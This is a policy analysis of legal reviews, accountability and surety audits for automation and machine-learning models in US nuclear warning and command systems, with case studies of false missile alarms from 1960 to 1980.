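Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has no treaty duty to do this, but its own policy requires similar reviews. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires lawyers to review autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems when the department buys or modifies them. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, and lawyers must complete a preliminary review of these weapons before formal development and another review before fielding.

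Like the Coons-Reed bill, the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a lawyer could exempt a program that merges radar feeds or estimates casualties. Besides legal review, the directive calls for weapon systems to use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. Neither provision applies to a warning program that is not classified as a weapon system, although other Pentagon rules may impose something similar.

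*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues for including such software by treating the programs that fuse sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike as a weapon system in their own right. The directive already goes some way towards this, since its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that use autonomy to point out possible targets to an operator or to prioritise them. The Protocol's phrase "means or method of warfare" is also broader than "weapon". A wrong co-ordinate can send a missile to the wrong place and kill people there, whether the error was in the missile's guidance or in the planner's database.

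The argument against classifying information systems as weapons is that, in ordinary usage, a weapon causes harm, whereas a radar or a map only informs someone who may cause harm. If everything that informs an attack were a weapon, lawyers would have to review weather forecasts and email. A weapons review is also a poor test of accuracy because it determines whether the law would forbid a system's use, and a program that counts missiles is lawful even if its counts are wrong.

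These objections are stronger for warning software than for targeting software. A program that identifies targets or estimates civilian deaths supplies facts on which distinction and proportionality depend, so a lawyer should examine how it does so. A warning program indicates whether an attack is under way, which matters mainly under the law on resorting to force. That law requires self-defence to be a necessary and proportionate response to an armed attack. A lawyer can point out that retaliation for an attack that never happened would fail this test, but engineers are better placed to find out how often the program would cause such retaliation.

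Governments have not settled what the law requires of an automated step or who answers for its errors. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive update ordered by NSPM-11 could have clarified the definition, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. Congress has also added provisions on legal reviews, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, but they concern lethal autonomous weapons.

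### A wrong number and a commander who relies on it

Suppose the president asks for a limited nuclear option against a command bunker outside a town. A program uses mobile-phone activity to estimate that 4,000 civilians are close enough to suffer serious harm. The true number is 40,000, but the program misses most of them because a power cut has knocked their phones offline. A lawyer and the STRATCOM commander see the figure of 4,000 and judge the expected harm proportionate. The commander recommends the option and the president orders it.

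The error affects proportionality rather than distinction, because the bunker is a military objective. Proportionality depends on the harm the commander expected, not the harm that followed. A Nuremberg tribunal applied this principle in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he believed Soviet troops were about to pursue him. They were not, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because his judgement was honest and the facts, as they appeared to him, could justify it. Britain attached a related standard to its ratification of the Protocol, under which commanders have to decide on the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them at the time.

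"Reasonably available" information includes more than what is on the screen. If the display showed that the phone data were two days old, the rule on precautions probably required the commander to ask an analyst to compare the estimate with a census if she had two hours, but probably not if she had two minutes. If the program's testers knew that it undercounted during power cuts and never told her, she could reasonably have relied on the number, and the testers were at fault. A criminal conviction would require more than a careless estimate. According to Hayes, STRATCOM's lawyers describe the standard for criminal liability as "clearly excessive" harm.

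After the strike, an investigator can tell these cases apart only with a record of what the commander saw, when she saw it and what else she could have asked for. The program may have since revised its estimate or been replaced by a newer version. Witnesses who know the death toll will also find it hard to remember how plausible an estimate of 4,000 once looked. Commanders also have reason to want this record, because it could show that they acted lawfully on an inaccurate estimate.

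### When everyone relied on someone else

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could be held responsible for a wrongful killing by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers for choices they neither made nor could predict, especially if they had warned of the risk, or to blame the commander for a target the machine chose. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Since Sparrow believed someone must be answerable for deaths in war, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

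His argument does not apply directly to nuclear decision support, because a person still chooses to attack, but it suggests a weaker version. The president relied on the commander, the commander relied on the program, and the programmers relied on tests that did not include a power cut. Each of them may have acted reasonably, in which case no one is to blame for a terrible mistake.

This can happen without any AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mislocated the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal later decided that the aircrew bore no responsibility for the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders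 should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

One reply to Sparrow is command responsibility, the doctrine that superiors can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits software badly, since a program cannot commit a crime. The commander's own duty to take precautions is a better basis for blame. An officer who uses a program after learning that it undercounts civilians can be held responsible for that choice. But this basis works only if somebody tested the program and told the officer the results.

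Another reply is state responsibility, under which a state answers for what its armed forces do even if no individual is found guilty. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States paid more than $30 million to China and the victims, although it called the payment to the victims voluntary. This fills part of the gap in peacetime or a small war. It is much less convincing after a nuclear strike, when the harm may be beyond compensation and no court could force a nuclear-armed state to pay. If the mistake was reasonable, the state also may not have broken any rule on proportionality.

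Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, warned of the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still went to the operators who misread the situation.

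The officers who rate a missile alert are in a similar position. If they forward a false alarm, their names will be in the record at minute 4, but the record may not include whoever chose the rule, approved the test or cut the number of analysts.

According to the Arms Control Association, Russia considers the human decision-maker responsible for using force. That rules out blaming the machine, but it does not identify who answers for the work that informed the decision. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight, so it is hard to say who should have overseen a given step. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the Department of Defense directive adopts for weapon systems, are better on this point because they hold personnel responsible for developing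 and deploying AI as well as using it.

NSPM-11 also makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but only for upholding its rules against censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and protections for civil liberties and privacy. The White House text does not assign anyone responsibility for a false missile warning or a mistaken estimate of civilian deaths.

### A president who decides alone

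In the United States, the human decision-maker is the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle traces the written policy to 1948. The president may consult advisers but doesn't have to. Once the president gives the order, military advisers must transmit and implement it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The duty of US armed forces members to obey covers only lawful orders, and following an illegal order is no defence. Lieutenant William Calley was convicted for his part in the 1968 My Lai massacre despite his plea that he had followed orders (Popular Information, *“Just following orders” is not a defense for war crimes*, 2026). In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, said that he would respond to an illegal nuclear order by offering the president alternatives (Insinna, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch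 order*, 2017).

This might do little to restrain a determined president. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) points out that the president could replace an officer who refused. Refusals lower down would have to be widespread to stop a launch. Knight-Boyle explains that two of the five launch crews in a missile squadron can launch its missiles, so at least four crews would have to refuse. Kehler and Weaver are more confident that the system would stop a president who ordered a strike out of nowhere, because with no missiles on the way there would be no deadline, and officers and lawyers would have time to object.

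A president who responds to a false alarm is a harder case. Shulkitas (2026) explains in *The Discipline of Refusal* that officers have a clear rule only for manifestly unlawful orders. An order to retaliate against an apparent attack, using an option that lawyers approved years ago, would not look unlawful to anyone who received it. According to STRATCOM's 2018 briefing, subordinates may also presume that an order is lawful unless they know otherwise, and ordinarily they are not expected to second-guess a superior's judgement of proportionality. Launch crews also could not see the sensor data behind the alarm.

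An officer can report that a satellite feed looks wrong without disputing policy or challenging the president's authority, provided that the report reaches the president before the order goes out. There is a reasonable case against giving officers a wider right to refuse orders. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) argue in *Who Checks the President?* that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public should be the ones to check contentious policies. An officer who could block any order he or she thought unwise would also weaken the guarantee that the weapons work when the president wants them to.

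The president is also the hardest person to hold to account afterwards. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. A nuclear order would very likely fall into one of these two categories. Congress could impeach a sitting president, but the military could court-martial the warning officer much more easily.

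## How are nuclear weapon systems audited today?

The US nuclear surety programme, which keeps nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control, is supposed to find faults before they lead to a mistaken attack. It audits each weapon system at least every five years, and a machine-learning model would struggle to meet its strict software rules. But those rules apply mainly to weapons and the equipment that launches them, while most proposals for AI concern warning, planning and communications.

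### Four standards, one of them rewritten

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction that took effect on 17 December of that year, sets four standards for every nuclear weapon system:

1. A weapon that has been in an accident, or that a crew has jettisoned, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
2. Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon without a war order or the direction of a competent authority.
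3. Nobody may do so inadvertently, either in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
4. Nobody may gain unauthorised access or take unauthorised action, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised launch of a weapon.

The first three standards repeat the wording of the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which the Pentagon last revised in 2021. The old fourth standard required only "adequate security" and referred to a separate directive on protecting the weapons. In the Department of Defense's press statement *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the official Deborah Rosenblum said the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. According to the statement, the department changed them because modernised weapons rely more on digital technology, which brings new cyber vulnerabilities.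 The new text covers remote hacking, but the instruction's glossary still defines unauthorised access as close physical proximity to a weapon, so a remote intrusion would have to count as an unauthorised action instead.

The new standard may not yet be in force. The instruction postpones any change to the standards until the Pentagon and the armed services revise their detailed rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), issued in January, implements the instruction but cites the 2014 manual, so auditors may still be using the old wording.

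In this programme, to "prevent" an event means to make it as unlikely as possible. The manual limits the chance that faulty components set off a warhead before launch to one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million per accident. Its safety criteria set no such limit on how often warning software may report an attack that isn't happening.

### What prompts an audit

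The Department of Defense manual provides for several kinds of audit over a nuclear weapon system's life. For each audit, the service responsible for the weapon convenes a nuclear weapon system surety group, a panel that disbands once the service has accepted its report.

| Audit | When it takes place | What the group examines |
|---|---|---|
| Initial safety study | After the early design and cost study, before full-scale engineering | The proposed design and the plan for using it |
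| Preliminary and interim safety studies | During development, if the service decides it needs them | Changes to the design, and safety criteria that the system fails or that officials have waived |
| Preoperational safety study | Early enough for approved safety rules to be in place 60 days before the system enters service | Procedures, launch analyses and draft safety rules |
| Operational safety review | By the second year of service, then at least every five years, or sooner if changes or experience require it | Operating history, crews at work and unfinished business from earlier audits |
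| Special safety study | When the service considers one necessary, or the responsible assistant secretary of defense requests one | Unsafe conditions, accidents, modifications, new equipment or changes in how the weapon would be used |

The five-year deadline allows no discretion. An accident or a modification can prompt a special study, but only if someone decides that one is necessary. The Energy Department and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that works on weapons of mass destruction, can request one only through the assistant secretary. The decision often rests with the organisation that a study would delay, though some discretion is sensible because no service could convene a panel for every minor modification.

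The service must send the group's members a package of data at least 30 days before an audit starts. The group then hears briefings, checks the status of earlier recommendations and watches crews work, with training or inert weapons where possible. It also reviews how units authenticate launch orders and reads two analyses of how a weapon might be launched wrongly, one covering deliberate misuse and the other accidents. The accident analysis usually relies on a fault tree or a similar estimate of risk.

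An analyst builds a fault tree by starting with an accident, such as a missile leaving its silo without an order, and working backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the accident requires both a false launch signal and a broken lock, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year. If the two faults are independent, the chance of both is one in 100 million. But if a single power surge would cause both, the accident is at least as likely as the surge. This is called a common-cause failure, and an analyst who overlooks it can underestimate the risk by a factor of thousands.

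### Who sits on the group, and who has to act

A colonel, a Navy captain or a civilian of equal rank normally chairs the group. Members must know nuclear weapon systems well and have no direct responsibility for designing, developing or producing the system under study. They come from the armed services, STRATCOM, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and, by agreement, the Energy Department.

The reviewers are insiders, however. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Studies, Operational Safety Reviews and Safety Rules* (2023), four of the six permanent voting members represent parts of the Air Force, including the command that operates its nuclear missiles and bombers. The chair, who comes from the Air Force Safety Center, votes only to break a tie. STRATCOM, the Navy and the National Security Agency vote when the group discusses their area.

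The Energy Department takes part because it designs and builds the warheads, and because a 1983 agreement gives it a continuing share of responsibility for their safety while the military holds them. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of Defense* (2009) sets a stricter independence requirement than the Pentagon does. The department's member must never have been responsible for designing, developing, producing or testing the weapon under study, and must not have the job of defending it. The department also reviews the safety rules that result from an audit, and can propose its own field review.

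Under the Pentagon's procedure, officials must resolve critical comments from the Joint Staff or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency before they seek approval for new safety rules, but they only have to consider those from the Energy Department. If the Energy Department still disagrees, it can take the dispute to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy Departments.

When members of a surety group cannot agree, the dissenters write a minority opinion in the same format as the main findings, and everyone who supports it signs it. After members sign the report, nobody may change it except to correct administrative errors. The service must then list the minority opinions in its own report and approve or reject each recommendation with reasons. If it disagrees with the group's majority or minority about whether the system meets the standards, it must explain why in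 the summary. These are good rules because they make it hard for a senior officer who overrules a dissenter to hide the dissent. A missile warning team has no time to write a minority opinion, but an officer's disagreement could still trigger a closer look.

The group can only make recommendations. The service decides which to accept, names a corrective action for each, and reports every 1 July on unfinished actions. The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment must approve new safety rules. If the group finds a hazard, its chair can recommend that operations stop at once, and the message making that recommendation must include any minority opinions.

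A system that fails the standards can stay in use, because the Department of Defense manual lets the group draft rules "that permit continued operations with an identified vulnerability". This option is defensible because the alternative might be to stand down part of the nuclear force over a fault that crews could work around. The manual does not require the military service to publish how often it uses this option.

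### Controls on people and components

At least two authorised people must be present for any operation on a nuclear weapon or designated components, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. The U.S. Air Force marks "no-lone zones" where this two-person rule applies. People with access to the Energy Department's secrets about bypassing a weapon's safeguards may not serve on a two-person team that could reach a weapon.

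The two-person rule applies to weapons and their components, and the published text does not extend it to warning displays. If it did apply to them, two officers who read the same number off the same screen would not satisfy it, because neither could detect that the number was wrong. One of them would need another source, such as the raw sensor data.

Personnel reliability assurance, the programme for vetting people in nuclear jobs, has a wider scope than the surety programme. *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, by the historian Wellerstein (2018), summarises the 2017 rules, which cover both people who work on nuclear command and control systems and those who handle weapons. These people need US citizenship, a security clearance, technical skill, emotional stability and a positive attitude towards nuclear duty, and their superiors must keep evaluating them. The Pentagon therefore continuously evaluates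 officers at command-and-control consoles, even if the surety programme does not cover the software they use.

The service must certify equipment, software and procedures before anyone uses them with a nuclear weapon, and again after any modification that could degrade surety. Some ordinary equipment counts as certified without separate approval, but Department of the Air Force design criteria require new approval after any software change that could affect how it works. Inspectors also examine each unit that stores, maintains or transports nuclear weapons, normally at least once every 24 months.

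The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) contains the most detailed published rules for software. Its rules centre on "critical signals", such as the commands that arm or launch a weapon and the data that confirm its target. Software that can alter a critical signal goes through a full cross-check. Reviewers from a separate company or agency look for errors and sabotage, and keep their methods secret from the developers. They then rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the delivered version bit by bit. The developers may not take on a former reviewer for at least three years. Less sensitive software gets a lighter analysis, and a minor update may need only a selection of earlier tests.

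The same manual has a clearer rule on human control than any of the government promises. A person must initiate critical signals, except commands that make a weapon safe, which the system may send by itself. Designers should avoid a system that prepares a weapon for arming unless an operator stops it, an arrangement known as a human on the loop.

### How much of the warning network is covered?

Going by the published definitions, audits of nuclear weapon systems cover very little of the automation in command and control. The 2024 instruction defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon, its means of delivery, and the associated equipment, facilities, procedures and people. That includes a launch console. But a satellite that detects Russian missiles is not a means of delivery, and it would be a stretch to call software that merges radar feeds or drafts options for the president "support equipment".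 For command and control, the Department of Defense instruction refers officials to a classified directive. The separate certification that Hays describes for systems carrying nuclear warnings and orders is also secret. It may be as demanding as the process for weapon systems, but outsiders cannot compare them.

The Air Force's instruction on surety groups also excludes the Space Force, which operates the missile-warning satellites. The Air Force's general surety policy does apply to the Space Force, as do its software criteria unless the Space Force has written its own. Neither the policy nor the criteria make a warning satellite part of a nuclear weapon system.

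An exemption for decision-support software shows the difficulty with limiting certification to the weapon. The Department of the Air Force software manual does not require nuclear safety certification for aircraft mission-planning software, because the operator "establishes human intent by entering targeting data". This is reasonable when the operator knows what the target should be. If the software chose the aim point and the operator only copied the co-ordinates, entering them would show that a person was involved, but not that the co-ordinates were right. The exemption would probably not apply to a planning tool that sent its output straight to the weapon, because no operator would enter the data.

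One regular audit does cover the wider network. In December 2017, Congress made an annual assessment of NC3's resilience to cyberattack compulsory. The first assessment is classified, but Breaking Defense reported in December 2020 that it had alarmed members of Congress. They used the 2021 defence act to demand a plan for carrying out its recommendations, with a schedule, resources and an oversight mechanism. They also wanted a concept for defending the network and a clear division of responsibilities. The public record does not show what the assessors found or how much of it the Pentagon has fixed.

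Assessing software every year is much better than assessing it every five years, but the annual assessment focuses on resilience to attackers. A model could be secure and still mistake an unusual space launch for a missile. Independent fail-safe reviews have a wider scope, but they are not part of the regular surety cycle.

### Would a learned model pass?

If the Pentagon applied the Air Force's software rules to a machine-learning model that rates missile warnings, the model could meet some of them. The rules call for deterministic execution, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Engineers can usually achieve this with a trained network by fixing its settings and hardware. The rules also treat parameters and data files as software, so the audit would cover a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

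Reading the code would be much less useful. The manual calls for all source code to be "intelligible and easily audited". A neural network's weights, which determine how it classifies a heat signature, cannot meet that standard, even though the code that runs the network can.

Fault trees have a similar problem, because analysts need to know what can go wrong. The same problem affects the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an August 2026 order on work with nuclear explosives that requires two independent safeguards against each "credible scenario" for an accidental detonation. Engineers can list fires, dropped components and faulty cables. But a learned model can fail while every part of it works, simply because an input differs from its training data, and nobody can list all such inputs beforehand. An analyst could add "the model is wrong" to the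 tree as a single fault and estimate its probability from test results. That estimate would be only as reliable as the simulated attacks used in the tests, and a second model trained on the same simulations would not be an independent safeguard.

The Energy Department's order also ranks safeguards. Engineers should eliminate a hazard if they can, design protection against it if they can't, and rely on administrative measures only where design is not enough. Having a person check a model's output would presumably count as an administrative measure, the least preferred type.

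Retraining conflicts with the rules more directly. The Department of the Air Force bans software that can modify its own instructions. A model that kept learning in service would defeat the purpose of the ban, which is to keep the running program the same as the certified one, even if weights don't count as instructions. Even occasional retraining makes the lighter tests hard to justify, because testers normally decide what to retest by tracing which sections of a program changed, and retraining can change nearly every weight at once.

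A commercial model would face further obstacles. Developers may use commercial or open-source software only if they can obtain and fully review the source code, but companies rarely release the weights and training data of their best models. Reviewers could confirm that a delivered file was the one they had tested, but to rebuild it, as they do with ordinary software, they would have to repeat the training, which is expensive and rarely produces exactly the same weights. They would also find it very hard to rule out sabotage through the training data.

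The manual also exempts some commercial facility-control software that has been on sale for at least five years, even in different versions. A long record is informative for an ordinary control program because successive versions usually share most of their code, but successive AI models with the same name may have little else in common.

The Air Force may have changed some of these details. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), staff were rewriting the software manual in June 2025 and expected to publish a new edition that year.

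### Freezing the model

The best way to address the retraining problem is to freeze the model. The Pentagon would keep a copy of the weights on its own computers, certify that version and treat every update as a design change. Suppliers could not alter the model without notice. Reviewers could check that the file in use matches the certified one, and an investigator could replay a bad output if the logs identified the version and the input. The surety programme already requires recertification after a significant modification, so this needs no new principle.

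Putting an update through the full weapons procedure would be slow. Members would receive the data 30 days before the study, and new safety rules could take another 60 days after it, which adds up to three months without counting the study itself or the software cross-check. A warning model might not need new weapon safety rules, so its certification could be quicker, but the certified model would still often be older than those on public sale. This delay is not a serious objection for NC3, where many systems dated from the 1980s, as Breaking Defense reported in 2020.

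A more serious drawback of freezing the model is that its surroundings would keep changing. An adversary might deploy a missile with a different exhaust plume, or new satellites might supply data with different kinds of noise. The model could become less accurate even though its own files had not changed. Officials would then have to choose between a certified model with a known weakness and a better one that nobody had certified, and in a crisis they might be tempted to waive the rules. The model should therefore also be recertified when its inputs change significantly. The Air Force already has part of the method, because reviewers who cross-check a modified program must also analyse every component that interfaces with it.

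Freezing the model also leaves its errors in place. Reviewers would therefore have to test it on a very wide range of cases and certify it only for the conditions those tests represent. In other conditions, officers would have to work from the sensor data without the model. Surety groups already write rules that let a flawed weapon system operate within limits. They could do the same for the model, provided that the system can detect when it is outside those limits.

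The Pentagon would not need to put the same effort into reviewing every model. It could reasonably follow the pattern of the Air Force's levels of software review, with a full independent cross-check for a model that rates missile warnings and a much lighter review for one that predicts when a generator will need repair.

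## How did human review work during past false alarms?

The American warning network produced false alarms despite audits, so officers had to judge each one as it arrived. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held about 3,850 conferences for this purpose, or roughly seven a day. The public record of those eighteen months is unusually good because a series of embarrassing failures led to two official inquiries, and the US government has since declassified many of the officials' memoranda from the time. Much less is public about earlier alarms or Soviet ones.

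### Three levels of conference

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described the review procedure, which involved four command posts: NORAD's headquarters, Strategic Air Command (SAC, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's command centre, and its backup at Fort Ritchie.

| Conference | What triggered it | Who joined | What it could do | How many |
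|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | A detection that needed explaining, or a change to the sensors that might produce odd data | Duty officers at the command posts | Decide whether the data showed a threat to North America | 1979: 1,544 routine, 78 for possible threats. January to June 1980: 2,159 routine, 69 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Work out the nature of the threat and order early steps to help forces survive | Four in 1979 and 1980, up to the report in October |
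| Missile attack | The threat persisted | All senior personnel, including the president | Put the alarm before the person who could order retaliation | None, ever |

Satellites prompted many of the display conferences because they had to be sensitive enough never to miss a launch, and other sources of heat can resemble a rocket. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites during a display conference and then told the other posts whether the launch was a threat.

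Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack, so SAC did not have to wait for any of this review.

In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. That is probably a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, describes the response as one level lower.

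Two of the four threat assessments concerned real objects. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) recounts that one of three West Coast radars indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

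Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system. But NORAD rated the system and the threat separately, so this probably meant only that the radar was working. He recalled another radar reporting a track with high confidence a few weeks earlier. That radar had also been accurate, but the object it was tracking was space debris.

The other case, in March 1980, involved real Soviet missiles on a training launch. The possible paths for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began.

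### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system misidentified them as a possible missile attack. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a declassified history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, covers the incident in a few lines. The system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filtering. The history does not record who noticed the problem, how long it took or whether any forces went on alert.

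The missing impact points were good evidence that the alarm was false, since missiles attacking North America would have impact points there. Officers also had reason to distrust the radar. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* dates its first limited operation to 1 October, four days before the alarm. Thule still lacked the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms, because the Pentagon had capped the budget. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the moon.

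Later accounts add more dramatic details. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the radar signals indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. In another popular story, an officer dismissed the alarm because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Wainstein and colleagues mention none of these details. Some may be true, but they are weak evidence of how the review worked.

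### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research institute, puts the number at 1,400 missiles. The data came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. The scenario simulated an attack, so NORAD's staff could not immediately tell from the screen that the warning was false.

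Officers recognized the 1979 NORAD false alarm by checking sensor data. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. Officers there noticed discrepancies within a minute, and NORAD did so at about the same time. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200.

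Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the data to NORAD's formal assessment. The two times may have different starting points.

Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces went on alert. According to Brown, nobody activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on "full alert". Brown had an interest in playing the incident down, but he was writing to the president within two weeks of it, and it's hard to see how he could have overlooked a full alert.

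The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that international tension was low, so officers doubted the warning from the start. It repeats the common story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that story a distortion. Staff had been testing software on NORAD's computers, and a simulation "inexplicably" moved to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

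Brown nevertheless assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated the possibility of a repeat, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases, on 5 and 6 March 1980, in which test data passed as real. In the second, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff caught the error at once because NORAD had briefed everyone 72 hours earlier and kept a telephone line open throughout. Warning staff about a test works well against false data, but it might also make them slow to believe a real attack that comes while they expect a fake one.

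### The faulty chip, May and June 1980

The next fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody took any alert action. NORAD began a technical investigation but had not found the cause when the fault returned six days later.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still ordered its crews to their aircraft within two minutes and had them start the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's first report to Carter on the incident, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first false display. Six minutes later the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

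Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why officers rejected the data: no sensor had detected anything, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were shown different attacks. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the appropriate officers recognised the error within two or three minutes.

Ending the incident took much longer. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everybody knew there was no attack. But the call automatically triggered other measures, and a command aircraft in the Pacific prepared to take off. It left after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, about as long as a Soviet land-based missile would have needed to reach the United States.

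On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared on the screens at SAC and the Pentagon. Programmers had installed a software trap for this error, but it did not stop the false data. SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

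Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the device that put NORAD's data into messages for the other posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent these posts messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

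The most famous detail comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House official. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, called back to report 2,200, and canceled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Kimball is probably right, because the June alarm happened at the right time of night. But Gates's sequence is hard to fit into the official timeline. According to a NORAD log in Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, the Pentagon did not call the threat assessment conference until some 25 minutes after the first display. By then, every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. Neither Brown nor Hart and Goldwater mention the calls.

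Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that AI could help operators recognise when a faulty sensor has caused an alarm. In June 1980 the sensors were working, so a program that examined only their readings would have found nothing wrong. A simple rule that compared the numbers leaving NORAD with the numbers coming in would have caught the error. Agahi also describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. This software might have helped with the rocket body in October 1979, but it might not catch a good simulation, which would include plausible speeds and altitudes.

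### Petrov's judgement, September 1983

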